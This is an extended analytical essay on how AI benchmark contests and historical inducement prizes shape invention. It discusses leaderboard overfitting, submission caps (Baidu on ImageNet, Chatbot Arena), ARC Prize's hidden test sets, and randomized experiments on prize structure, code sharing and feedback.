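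The guarantee still requires a lot of test data, since halving the error takes about eight times as many test problems. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to less than six times by adding randomness to the method. A lower bound in the original paper shows that no method can reduce it below about four times. The guarantee also assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

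Blum and Hardt also devised a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, based on how much two entries' errors differ from question to question. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with only a few teams in the top ten changing places. So the Ladder did no harm there, but it had little to correct because the public scores weren't inflated.

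### How much overfitting happens in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If entrants had been overfitting heavily, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, including one with more than 35,000 submissions, both scores rose together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between them was usually below one percentage point.

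Five of those contests had larger gaps, for reasons other than repeated feedback. One did not split its public and private data at random, and the other four had very small test sets. All the data in one of those four came from brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which is over 80 times the size of ARC Prize's private set.

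There were small signs of overfitting. Public and private scores differed by more than chance alone would produce, especially among the best submissions, and teams' first submissions showed the least overfitting. This would be expected if teams slowly adapted to the public data, although similar entries could also have contributed, because chance would affect their scores in the same way.

The worst case didn't occur, plausibly because entrants were trying to solve the problem rather than attack the leaderboard, and because many used the same standard software, which made their entries correlated. Blum and Hardt add that someone who uses public scores only to check for a clear improvement is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily.

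Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. Their evidence cannot settle this because Kaggle already restricted how often people could submit. It does show that adaptive overfitting was a minor problem under those restrictions when test sets were large. Differences between the public and private data were a more serious problem, including for the Walmart forecasters who assumed that one June would resemble the previous one.

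### Extra attempts: Baidu and Chatbot Arena

In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu broke a submission cap on ImageNet, then the best-known test of image recognition. The rules allowed two submissions a week, or about 48 over the period in question. According to ImageNet (2015), a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days. The organisers said the extra submissions let the team pick the best of many similar systems and choose which methods to develop further. They asked Baidu not to take part for 12 months.

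According to The Register (2015), Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The test set contained 100,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 points. With 200 independent, equally good systems, luck would make the best one's error rate look about 0.18 points lower than it was, nearly as much as Baidu's lead over Google. Baidu's systems were probably very similar to one another, so luck alone would have given them a smaller advantage. But this calculation leaves out the benefit of using test scores to guide research.

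The dispute was also about how to read the rule. Ren Wu, the project's lead author, argued in a letter quoted by AIwire (2015) that "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week" applied to each person, which would have allowed a team of five about 260 submissions. Baidu's own review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed Wu, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*. A submission cap has to state that it applies to each team as a whole, and organisers need some way to link accounts to teams.

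Chatbot Arena had a similar problem that came from its own policy. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Unlike a Kaggle contest, the Arena had no private test set to check the chosen version afterwards.

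To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. These were single comparisons with wide margins of error, but they illustrate how a company that can hide the lower score can turn such noise into a higher rank. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

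Private testing also gave companies more of the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising that data from zero to 70% of the training mix increased the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved its performance on other tasks. The model had become better at Arena-style questions, so testing it on new questions of the same kind would not have exposed the gains as overfitting. The researchers recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

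### ARC's hidden puzzles

ARC Prize divides its problems according to who can see them. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists the sets for ARC-AGI-2:

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone | Building systems |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Checking progress |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies whose models the organisers test | Commercial models and the contest's public leaderboard |
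| Private | 120 | Organisers only | Final ranking |

Testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private puzzles to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some could still leak. The fully private puzzles never leave the contest's offline computers. Since 2025, Chollet and colleagues have also required entrants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, so teams can no longer wait for the results before deciding whether to keep their methods secret.

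One system gives an idea of how much tuning on the public puzzles inflates a score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver whose developer adjusted its settings on the public evaluation set. The solver scored 76.1% on that set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The gap of about three points is smaller than the standard error for 120 puzzles, so it could be entirely luck.

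Hidden puzzles offer less protection against a model that has learned the test's general style. In late 2025, while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the organisers gave it puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC material. They believe this helps models solve the puzzles, but could not say by how much or whether the developers had intended it.

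If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a company can train a model on the public ones, or on millions of imitations, and do well on both sets without the model having seen any private puzzle. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on the test's purpose. Such training is a legitimate way to get good at ARC puzzles, but the organisers want to measure how well a system handles something unfamiliar. The ban on internet access doesn't solve this either, since an open-weight model still has whatever it learned in training.

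The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the public games as a demonstration that leaves out some of what the harder private games contain. A high public score is therefore weak evidence of a high private one. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) obtained nearly perfect results on the 25 public games and concluded only that the public set was exhausted. Two of the models it tested were released after the public games and could have recognised them, even though the researchers had removed the games' names.

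### AI help and crowded contests

AI assistants make it easier to produce and tune entries. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models the effect on contests where entrants can divide their time between two kinds of work. Creative work, such as finding a new way to represent the problem, yields more for people with greater expertise. Mechanistic work, such as trying many standard settings, yields the same for everyone, and AI makes it more productive.

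As a simplified example, suppose an hour of creative work adds four points for an expert and one for a novice, while an hour of mechanistic work, such as tuning settings, adds two for either. The expert will do creative work, the novice will tune settings, and the expert will score higher. If AI raises the points from tuning to five an hour, both will tune and score the same. The scores then no longer distinguish experts from novices, and the organiser gets no new ideas.

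Qiu and colleagues define performance manipulation as doing more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, only because of competition. In their model, weaker entrants do this, while stronger ones respond to competition with more creative work too. Giving the top places a larger share of the prize money reduces manipulation, because people then aim for higher scores and tuning brings diminishing returns.

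They tested parts of the model on about 1,500 programs from 28 Kaggle contests, using a language model to count the techniques in each. Experts used 0.4 more creative techniques than other entrants in the same contest (the average was 0.9) and about the same number of mechanistic ones. The measurement is rough, since only 63% of the "creative" labels matched those of a stronger language model. The contests also ended before ChatGPT appeared, so the data can't be used to test the prediction about powerful AI. The model assumes that AI helps only with routine work. If AI also supplies the new ideas, a contest may still produce good methods but will reveal even less about its entrants.

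Easy entry also leaves organisers with more submissions than they can check, as OpenAI found in Parameter Golf. In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an organiser who admits only a set number of the most able registrants and announces the ability of the best person excluded. If effort costs rise linearly with effort, an organiser who wants the best winning entry should admit two people and give the whole prize to the winner.

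The result is easiest to see in a very large field, where the finalists all have nearly the same ability. With m finalists, one who would beat a share P of potential finalists beats all m − 1 rivals with probability P^(m−1), and in equilibrium puts in effort worth that fraction of the prize. The best effort is worth m/(2m − 1) of the prize on average, which is two-thirds with two finalists, 53% with ten, and close to one-half without a shortlist. Shortlisting two people therefore improves the winning entry by a third compared with having no shortlist. Each finalist's effort is worth 1/m of the prize on average, so total effort equals the value of the prize however many people the organiser admits.

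This agrees with Che and Gale's case for inviting two suppliers, but the organiser has to know in advance who is most able. The obvious guide is past contest results, which favour people who are good at existing methods. Choosing entrants this way would defeat much of the purpose of an open contest for an organiser who hopes an outsider will bring an unusual design.

### What hidden tests reward

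Private test sets make memorising answers pointless and tuning an entry to the public problems less useful. They reward methods that also work on new problems, as long as the new problems resemble the old ones. Submission caps work less directly. An entrant with only a few official scores has to set aside some training data as a substitute test, and can then run as many trials on it as time and money allow. This tuning can no longer distort the leaderboard, but it still uses computation that the cap doesn't limit.

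Neither submission limits nor private test sets can favour a property that the score leaves out. If a readable program and an opaque network give the same answers, they get the same score on every test set, hidden or not. Better testing might even lead teams to give readability less attention. When luck matters less, each real gain in accuracy raises a team's chance of winning by more, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that stronger rewards for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work.

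An organiser who scored readability would need hidden tests for that too. Suppose reviewers rated entries by how well the explanations let them predict a system's behaviour. If entrants saw those ratings after every submission, they could tune their explanations to the particular cases and reviewers, just as others tune predictions to a public leaderboard. The final ratings would have to use new cases and preferably new reviewers. Because reviewers cost far more than automatic scoring, the test would probably be small, and repeated feedback distorts the results of small tests most.

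## What the history of prizes shows about steering invention

An organiser who wants to steer invention needs to know which entry performs best and whether anyone would have built it without the contest. A hidden test can show only the first. Prizes for machines go back about three centuries, and economists have compared some of them with patent records to see whether inventors shifted their work toward what the prizes rewarded.

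### What would have happened anyway

In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Williams separates three questions about a prize's additionality: whether the technology would have appeared anyway, whether the prize brought it forward, and whether the prize made it better. All three require a comparison with what would have happened without the prize, which nobody can observe.

Williams gives the example of the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at less than $10,000 each. Several firms were already investing in faster sequencing when the sponsors announced the prize. The sponsors may have chosen the goal because it looked useful, and investors could have seen that too. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that prizes work. Sponsors had paid all but a handful of about 200 prizes on a 2009 list, but they may have picked goals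 that somebody was about to reach.

Whether a prize succeeds also depends on what the sponsor wants. Suppose inventors normally patent 100 harvesting machines a year, and patent 115 in a year with a prize. Of the extra 15, six come from people who would otherwise have improved ploughs, and four from people who had a design ready and held it back for the prize year. The prize has therefore added five inventions overall. But a sponsor who cares only about harvesting has gained eleven, because the six that replaced plough improvements also count.

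An organiser who wants AI researchers to build readable systems instead of opaque ones is in a similar position. The aim is to redirect work, which means losing whatever the researchers would have done otherwise. That loss is probably real, because prizes seem to redirect existing inventors more than they create new ones. The magazine essay *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022) argues that past winners were overwhelmingly people already working on other problems.

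### A century of farm-machinery prizes

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) is the most detailed attempt to measure the effect of inducement prizes. It covers the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939 and gave prizes for new farm machinery. The Society announced the categories, money and medals a year ahead. Its engineers then tested the entries, often on working farms. For ploughs, they measured how hard the horses had to pull and how long the team took to work a given area. Over the century, 15,032 inventions competed and the Society made 1,986 awards.

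Judges could also withhold a prize. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind cut corn into sheaves, but the judges decided none of the entries worked well enough. A year later they awarded it to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

A simple comparison of prizes and patents would be misleading, because the Society might have offered prizes in fields that were already booming. Brunt and colleagues therefore focused on 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation. One year's prizes were for tillage and drainage, the next year's for cultivating and harvesting crops, and the third year's for preparing crops for market and making cattle feed. The Society had set this order in 1855, mainly because it had too many entries to test at once. Invention in each field is unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same three-year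 cycle by chance.

The researchers tested whether a category had more entries and patents in years when the Society offered it more money or medals. They allowed for permanent differences between categories, for changes that affected every category in a given year, and for long-term trends. They also counted patents that inventors later paid £50 to renew, since these were probably the more valuable ones. Their estimates for the rotation years were:

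| Change in the prizes | Entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +12% | Under +1% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | No clear effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +144% | +16% | +23% |

The gold-medal estimates are less reliable than they look. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied, at least five of them after the rotation ended. It also tended to offer money and gold medals together. Once the researchers controlled for the money, the effect of a gold medal on patents fell to 12%, and its effects on entries and renewed patents could no longer be distinguished from zero. The rotation also determined only when a group of machines became eligible. The Society apparently still chose which machines in the group deserved a gold medal, and may have chosen the most promising.

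Results from other years raise another doubt, because the prizes had no detectable effect on patents over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880. If the Society had favoured booming fields whenever it was free to choose, those longer periods should show a larger effect than the rotation years. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because inventors knew further ahead when their turn would come. But they acknowledge that a predictable schedule also made it easier to hold back a finished invention until the prize year, which would raise that year's patent count without raising the total.

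Some of the increase in patents may also reflect more patenting of the same inventions, because inventors had more reason to patent a machine they were about to show to competitors. But inventors patented fewer than a fifth of the entries, so patent counts miss most of what the prizes may have encouraged.

Brunt and colleagues conclude that redirected work cannot explain the gains. In the rotation years, 454 people entered at least twice, and 95 of them changed category at some point. These people were not significantly more likely to move into a category when it had prizes, but there were so few of them that the test could easily have missed a large effect. The central estimate is that a gold medal multiplied the odds of switching by 1.5, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 4.

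Inventors who patented farm machinery but never entered the competitions filed about 20% more patents in a category when the Society offered a gold medal there. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the prizes which improvements were in demand. The Society may also have chosen to offer gold medals in categories where everybody already expected progress.

Over the full century, doubling the number of money prizes in a category raised entries by about a quarter, while raising their average value did not increase entries. In a sample of 662 winners, the average prize was £9.70, about a third of the average machine's price of £30.25. Manufacturers complained that even winning did not cover their expenses, but they entered largely because the Society's approval was good advertising.

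### Prizes that excluded patents

Inventors could enter the farm-machinery trials and still patent their machines. The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, instead refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, examined about 2,500 of its awards from 1754 to 1850 and found that only 14.8% were for patentable inventions, and that even in manufacturing the share was just 37%.

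Inventors who expected to make money generally chose patents over prizes. John Morris, a carpenter, gave up a 20-guinea prize to patent an improvement to window shutters. Samuel Clegg patented a highly profitable gas meter in 1815, and the Society gave its gold medal to a small improvement on it. The prizes mostly attracted inventions whose owners expected little from the market, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

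The Society was also poor at choosing targets, and Henry Trueman Wood, a long-serving secretary, later called some of its efforts "quite futile". Between 1754 and 1782 it offered nearly 6,000 prizes and paid only about a third of them. Over half of the money went to the fine arts and only 16% to manufacturing and mechanics, although this was the start of the Industrial Revolution. In 1795 it offered prizes for spinning wheels, decades after other inventors had mechanised spinning. Khan also found that the fields in which it gave medals tended to have fewer patents in total by 1890.

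Works in Progress defends the ban on patented inventions, arguing that the Society did not want to spend limited funds on inventions that patents already encouraged, so it looked for useful things that nobody could patent profitably. It rewarded Henry Greathead for work on the lifeboat, and George Smart for a device that cleaned chimneys without sending children up them. If that was the aim, we would expect few famous industrial inventions among the winners.

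Khan's figures on patentable awards don't settle this disagreement, because we would expect them under either account. The unclaimed prizes and the spinning wheels are harder to defend, because they suggest the committees often misjudged what people could make or would want. The ban may have been a sensible way to avoid paying for inventions that would have appeared anyway, even though the Society chose its targets poorly.

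ARC Prize's publication rule puts entrants in much the same position, and the startup MindsAI made the same choice as Morris by keeping its code secret. The Royal Society of Arts had a similar problem in 1760, when it offered a prize for a method of catching rats. Several people applied, but none explained their methods well enough to win, because the prize was too small to make up for revealing their trade secrets. Requiring disclosure tends to exclude the methods that are worth most when kept secret.

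### The longitude prize

Britain's longitude prize is the usual model for modern inducement prizes. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's east–west position to a stated accuracy. Parliament specified the result and left the method open, though people already knew the main methods. A navigator could compare local time with a clock set to the time at home, or measure the moon's position against tables. As Works in Progress explains, the difficulty was making either method work at sea.

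The large prize seems to have achieved little in its first two decades. According to the Cambridge Digital Library, its commissioners, the Board of Longitude, held their first recorded meeting in July 1737 and agreed to pay the clockmaker John Harrison £250 after a trial of his sea clock on a voyage to Lisbon. They then funded his work for about three decades, which is why Works in Progress compares the Board to a modern agency that gives research grants.

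Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, give the prize more credit. Using data on inventors of marine clocks, they argue that the prize drew important inventors into the field, that progress payments helped fund their research, and that patents encouraged them to disclose their designs. An earlier version of the study, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015), reported that the timing of the progress payments had no systematic effect on entry or patents. Patenting also increased after the Board's time, as inventors refined the clocks.

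These findings are compatible if the prize attracted a few people whose work mattered and the payments kept them working, but each payment did not draw in many new inventors. It is hard to know what those few would have done without the prize. Harrison seems to have been working on clocks for more than a decade before he approached the Board. Tobias Mayer, whose lunar tables made the other method practical, was born nine years after the prize began and sent his results to Britain only after friends repeatedly urged him to.

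Progress payments could matter in AI contests too. Training caps don't limit what entrants spend on failed experiments, so an organiser who wants unusual designs from people without much money may have to pay for some of those experiments in advance.

### Awards that draw attention

Some evidence on steering comes from awards for finished work. Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the 1851 Crystal Palace Exhibition, where judges gave prizes to some of the technologies on display. After 1851, US patenting in the prizewinning technologies rose by 40% compared with other exhibits. The result held when the researchers allowed for earlier trends in each technology and for the quality of the patents. They also looked at technologies that had appeared on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity may explain much of the effect. Their method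 cannot rule out that the judges recognised technologies in which patenting was about to rise anyway.

Williams describes a study of Japan, where organisers had given 1.2 million prizes at 8,503 competitions by 1911. Most prizes carried no money, but they appear to have raised patenting by around 30%. If attention has effects this large, a contest might influence people who never enter it, as the farm-machinery medals may have done.

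Sigurdson (2021) examined how a modern inducement prize, the 2005 Grand Challenge, affected researchers' later careers. The Grand Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sigurdson compared participants with similar scientists who had not taken part, in a sample of more than 1,600 people. In the decade after the race, the number of different co-authors participants had per year rose by 31% relative to the comparison group. Participants were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. Sigurdson found signs that prizes can change the direction of research by helping people discover breakthrough ideas. However, the clearest results are about collaboration, and having more collaborators does not necessarily lead to better inventions.

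A contest can also attract attention without a large prize. Since 1994, researchers have competed in CASP, a regular test of how well they can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Winners mainly gain prestige. Works in Progress attributes dramatic improvements in these predictions to the contest's clear benchmarks for a problem that researchers already had some idea how to solve. The contest's effect is hard to isolate, because computers improved greatly over the same period and there was no similar field without a contest for comparison.

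### Prizes for efficiency

Prizes for efficient machines are the closest historical equivalent to capped AI contests, because they reward getting the same result from less fuel, labour or electricity. Whether the winning machines reached customers depended on how well the test matched what buyers wanted.

The Royal Agricultural Society's trials of steam engines tested how much work an engine did for the fuel it burned. In 1874 *Scientific American*, quoted by Brunt and colleagues, reported that the engines' economy and workmanship were improving extraordinarily from year to year, and said there was little doubt that users had benefited. Many of the entrants were manufacturers who came to the shows to sell, so improvements made for the trials had an obvious way to reach farms. But trial results alone do not show how economical ordinary engines were, because a maker could prepare one engine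 with unusual care for the test.

The Society's prize for steam ploughing used a broader standard. In 1856 it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that was an economical substitute for the plough or spade, and its engineers compared the time and labour the machines needed with what horse ploughing needed. John Fowler won in 1858 with a plough that a steam engine pulled across the field by cable, and his company later sold steam ploughs widely. The test resembled the decision a farmer faced, since a machine that saved fuel but cost more to use than horses would have done badly.

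The Super Efficient Refrigerator Program shows what can happen when a technical standard leaves out price. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for a refrigerator that met standards for energy use and environmental impact. Whirlpool won the technical competition in 1993, but most of the money depended on its selling at least 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. It sold fewer, and many observers blamed the high price. According to Williams, Whirlpool never received the prize. Williams sees the sales condition as a useful safeguard because it kept the sponsors from paying for a product that consumers did not want.

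The US Department of Energy's L Prize, which opened in 2008, offered $10 million for an LED replacement for the 60-watt light bulb. The replacement had to produce about as much light on no more than ten watts, and the department also tested its colour and durability. Philips won in 2011 and began selling the bulb the following year, at a much higher price than an ordinary bulb. LED bulbs soon became cheap and common. The prize may have sped up this change, but it is hard to say by how much, because other manufacturers were also developing LED bulbs and governments were tightening efficiency rules.

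Adding requirements to a prize can also put the goal out of reach. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents, give immediate results, and be simple enough for a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training. Nobody claimed the prize, perhaps because the money was too little or the conditions were too strict. An AI contest that required high accuracy, low cost and readable reasoning would run the same risk, although its organisers could adjust the thresholds from year to year.

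### How far the old prizes inform AI contests

Reviewers agree that little causal evidence supports the enthusiasm for prizes. Williams found only a few studies with a credible comparison and recommended randomised experiments, which researchers have since run on several contest rules. Karim Lakhani, who chaired the committee for the National Academies' 2019 workshop on prizes, said there that economists had written thousands of papers and textbooks on prize design, but that most of this work was theoretical. An official said that the European Commission had run 24 inducement prizes since 2012, and that the early ones had led to less commercialisation than the Commission expected. Brunt and colleagues' study is still the main attempt to measure how inducement prizes affect the amount of invention, and it is about Victorian farm machinery.

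That study is more relevant to AI than its subject suggests, because the prize money was small compared with what a successful machine could earn. The same was true of the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for it. Teams in both cases were after sales, reputation or the achievement itself. For a large AI company, the gap between the prize money and potential earnings is far wider. A prize that was not enough to get MindsAI to publish its code will hardly change what a leading laboratory trains. It is more likely to influence students, academics and small teams, who value recognition more.

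A prize can also add less when the market already rewards the same work. AI companies save money when a model needs less computation, so they want efficiency even without a prize. That helps explain why the Muon optimizer spread so quickly from the speedrun to large models, but it also means that a company might have developed it a little later without the contest. Customers pay less directly for reasoning that an overseer can follow. Khan, who is sceptical of prizes, told the National Academies workshop that they work best for activities that markets do not drive, and Works in Progress reaches a similar conclusion. By that standard, readable reasoning is a better subject for a prize than efficiency.

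Getting companies to adopt the winning methods would also be harder. Farmers had reason to buy a plough that needed fewer horses, but a company may have little reason to use a readable system that is slower or less accurate. Williams's discussion of the refrigerator prize suggests paying part of the prize only when people use the winning method. An AI contest could pay that part when a developer builds the method into a released model, or when independent auditors rely on it. Without such a payment, or a regulation that creates demand, the winning method may never be used outside a demonstration.

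None of these historical studies tested a resource cap. Most of the prizes specified a machine or a result and let inventors spend what they liked to achieve it. The studies therefore provide evidence on whether a contest can attract people to a subject, but little on whether limiting a resource changes the methods they use.

AI organisers could still use the Agricultural Society's rotation to test how caps affect the methods people develop. Suppose a contest has three tracks and tightens the run-time cap in one of them each year, in an order fixed in advance. Researchers could then compare the methods published for each track in its tight year and in its other years, without worrying that the organisers had tightened the cap where progress was already fastest. They would have to count results over all three years, because entrants who know the schedule can hold work back for the year that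 suits it. If organisers drew the order by lot, the comparison would be close to an experiment.

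## Experiments on contest rules

Researchers avoid the main weakness of the historical evidence by randomly assigning entrants to different contest rules. They have run such experiments on how organisers divide the prize money, when entrants see each other's code, and whether entrants see each other's scores.

### One prize or ten

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) describe a software contest they ran with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a biotechnology company. The 184 people who signed up were students and employees of technology firms, and about half joined in teams. They had 54 hours over a weekend to develop software to help small clinics and laboratories in Mexico get access to good medical equipment. The researchers randomly assigned each team or individual to one of two groups. The best entry in the first group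 won $15,000, while the ten best entries in the second shared the same sum, with $6,000 for first place and $600 each for fifth to tenth.

The prize structure made no clear difference to participation. About 33% of the single-prize group submitted a project, compared with 30% of the other group. Six industry experts rated the projects on novelty and four other qualities. Single-prize projects had an average novelty rank of 3.21, compared with 2.61 for the other group, where higher is better. If the prize structure had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 4% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall quality.

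Novelty was the only quality the researchers made a clear prediction about in advance, so the result is more credible than one picked out afterwards. But it comes from only 42 projects. The experts could also rate only what people submitted, and the single prize may have changed who finished. With a single prize, teams seemed more likely to submit and individuals slightly less likely. However, novelty was higher among both teams and individuals, so a shift towards teams probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

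The result agrees with Qiu and colleagues' prediction that top-heavy prizes draw people away from routine tuning. But in a survey before the results came out, most people in both groups, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, preferred several prizes. An organiser who wants unusual designs therefore has reason to be careful about letting entrants choose the rules. Novel designs may also be harder to oversee than familiar ones.

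### Sharing code during the contest

Parameter Golf entrants could read and copy rival entries during the contest, whereas ARC Prize winners publish their code at the end. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested the effect of this difference on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. They divided 733 people into three groups of similar skill and gave them two weeks to write a program that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second. All groups could see one another's scores, so the experiment tested the effect of sharing code rather than scores.

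| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Those who took part in the open group made an average of 3.9 submissions, against 6.9 in the closed group, and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. Yet their best program was much better, apparently because they built on each other's code. Of the 33 people who submitted, 30 had read other people's programs, with an average of 34 programs each. Scores in the open group tended to rise together, while those in the closed group went up and down independently.

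To measure variety, three experts recorded which of ten techniques each program used, and counted each combination as an approach. The open group tried fewer approaches in total, but it also made far fewer submissions, and it tried more than twice as many approaches per submission. Its submissions were more concentrated on a few approaches, which is stronger evidence that sharing narrowed the search. All of them used approaches that ranked in the top half by the highest score anyone in the experiment achieved with each. Entrants who could see which approaches worked seem to have spent little time on others.

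Each rule was tested on only one group, which is a serious limitation. Members of the open group influenced one another, so one very good early submission could have raised everybody's scores. The third group's results mostly fell between those of the other two, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't replace repeating the experiment. The payments also differed, because half of the open group's prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

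Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's better result may not hold elsewhere. They expect early sharing to help most when people already know a good approach, and keeping code private until the end to work better when a wide search is valuable. An organiser who wants an alternative to the leading opaque design probably needs a wide search. If everyone can copy the leader from the first day, few people will spend time on a readable design that starts ten points behind. ARC Prize's rule protects variety within a year, but perhaps not from one year to the next.

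### Showing the scores

A public leaderboard could increase or reduce effort. An entrant who is far behind may give up, but a strong entrant who would otherwise have stopped may continue after seeing that a rival is ahead.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied the effect of leaderboards in two ways. The first used records from 57 Kaggle contests. All of these had a leaderboard, so the data alone could not show what would have happened without one. The researchers therefore built a model in which entrants keep submitting as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost, fitted it to the records, and simulated each contest with the leaderboard hidden. This is called a structural estimate, and its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. On average, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%, but it lowered the best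 score in about a fifth of the contests.

They then ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 contests of five people each. The students had ten days to estimate the values of an unknown function, and the winner of each contest received a $50 gift card. A randomly chosen half of the contests had a leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 submissions on average, and the others about 8. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by about 30% of the average best score.

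The experiment found an effect in the same direction as the simulation, but the effect on submissions was far larger in the experiment. One likely reason is that students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, whereas entrants in the simulation could still see their own scores. The experiment may therefore mostly show that people stop working when they can't tell how they are doing.

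Organisers who hide scores to prevent adaptive overfitting may also reduce participants' effort. Blum and Hardt's Ladder might reduce it less, because it still shows clear improvements, but Lemus and Marshall did not test it. The best policy may also change during a contest. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) analysed a theoretical contest in which people work towards a success that arrives at random. They found that an organiser who wants the most effort should withhold feedback early on and later reveal each success as it happens.

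### Prizes before the deadline

AI contests usually pay out only on the final ranking. Early in such a contest, entrants know that rivals still have plenty of time to overtake them, so they have little reason to hurry. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, tested prizes that entrants could win earlier. They divided 405 students into 81 contests of five, each lasting 11 days with $100 in prizes, and randomly assigned each contest to one of three rules:

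- The leader at the end received the full $100.
- The leader after nine days received $30, and the leader at the end received $70.
- The first person to reach a set level of accuracy received $30, and the leader at the end received $70.

Compared with the single final prize, the accuracy milestone reduced the best entry's error by about a third of the average error. The total number of submissions did not detectably change, but more of them came in the first four days. The prize for the leader after nine days had no clear effect on the best entry.

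This is consistent with Graff Zivin and Lyons's finding in favour of a single prize, because the alternative they tested paid people who finished as low as tenth, while the milestone paid only the first person to achieve something difficult.

An organiser has to choose the milestone well. Lemus and Marshall set theirs at the median winning result from their earlier experiment on the same problem. In their simulations of the 57 Kaggle contests, a milestone tailored to each contest, combined with a final prize, increased submissions by 37%, but the same milestone for every contest increased them by only 8%. Six prizes, awarded at regular intervals to whoever was leading, increased submissions by about 30% whether or not they were tailored to each contest. Such prizes might suit an organiser who doesn't know how hard a problem is, although a single prize of this kind showed no clear benefit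 in the student experiment.

A milestone could also reward something other than accuracy, such as readability. An organiser could pay the first entrant whose system passed a readability test and keep the main prize for the final ranking. Entrants would then have a reason to work on readability early, before they had committed to an opaque design. But a readability test would be slower and easier to dispute than the students' milestone, which was an exact number that a computer could check.

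### The number of rivals

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used differences in the number of competitors that arose almost by accident, rather than an experiment. TopCoder held regular contests in which programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. It divided entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly with others in the same room. Some rooms had fewer people because the number of entrants was not an exact multiple of 20 and some entrants never turned up. The researchers compared rooms working on the same problem, 9,661 cases in all, and adjusted for differences in skill.

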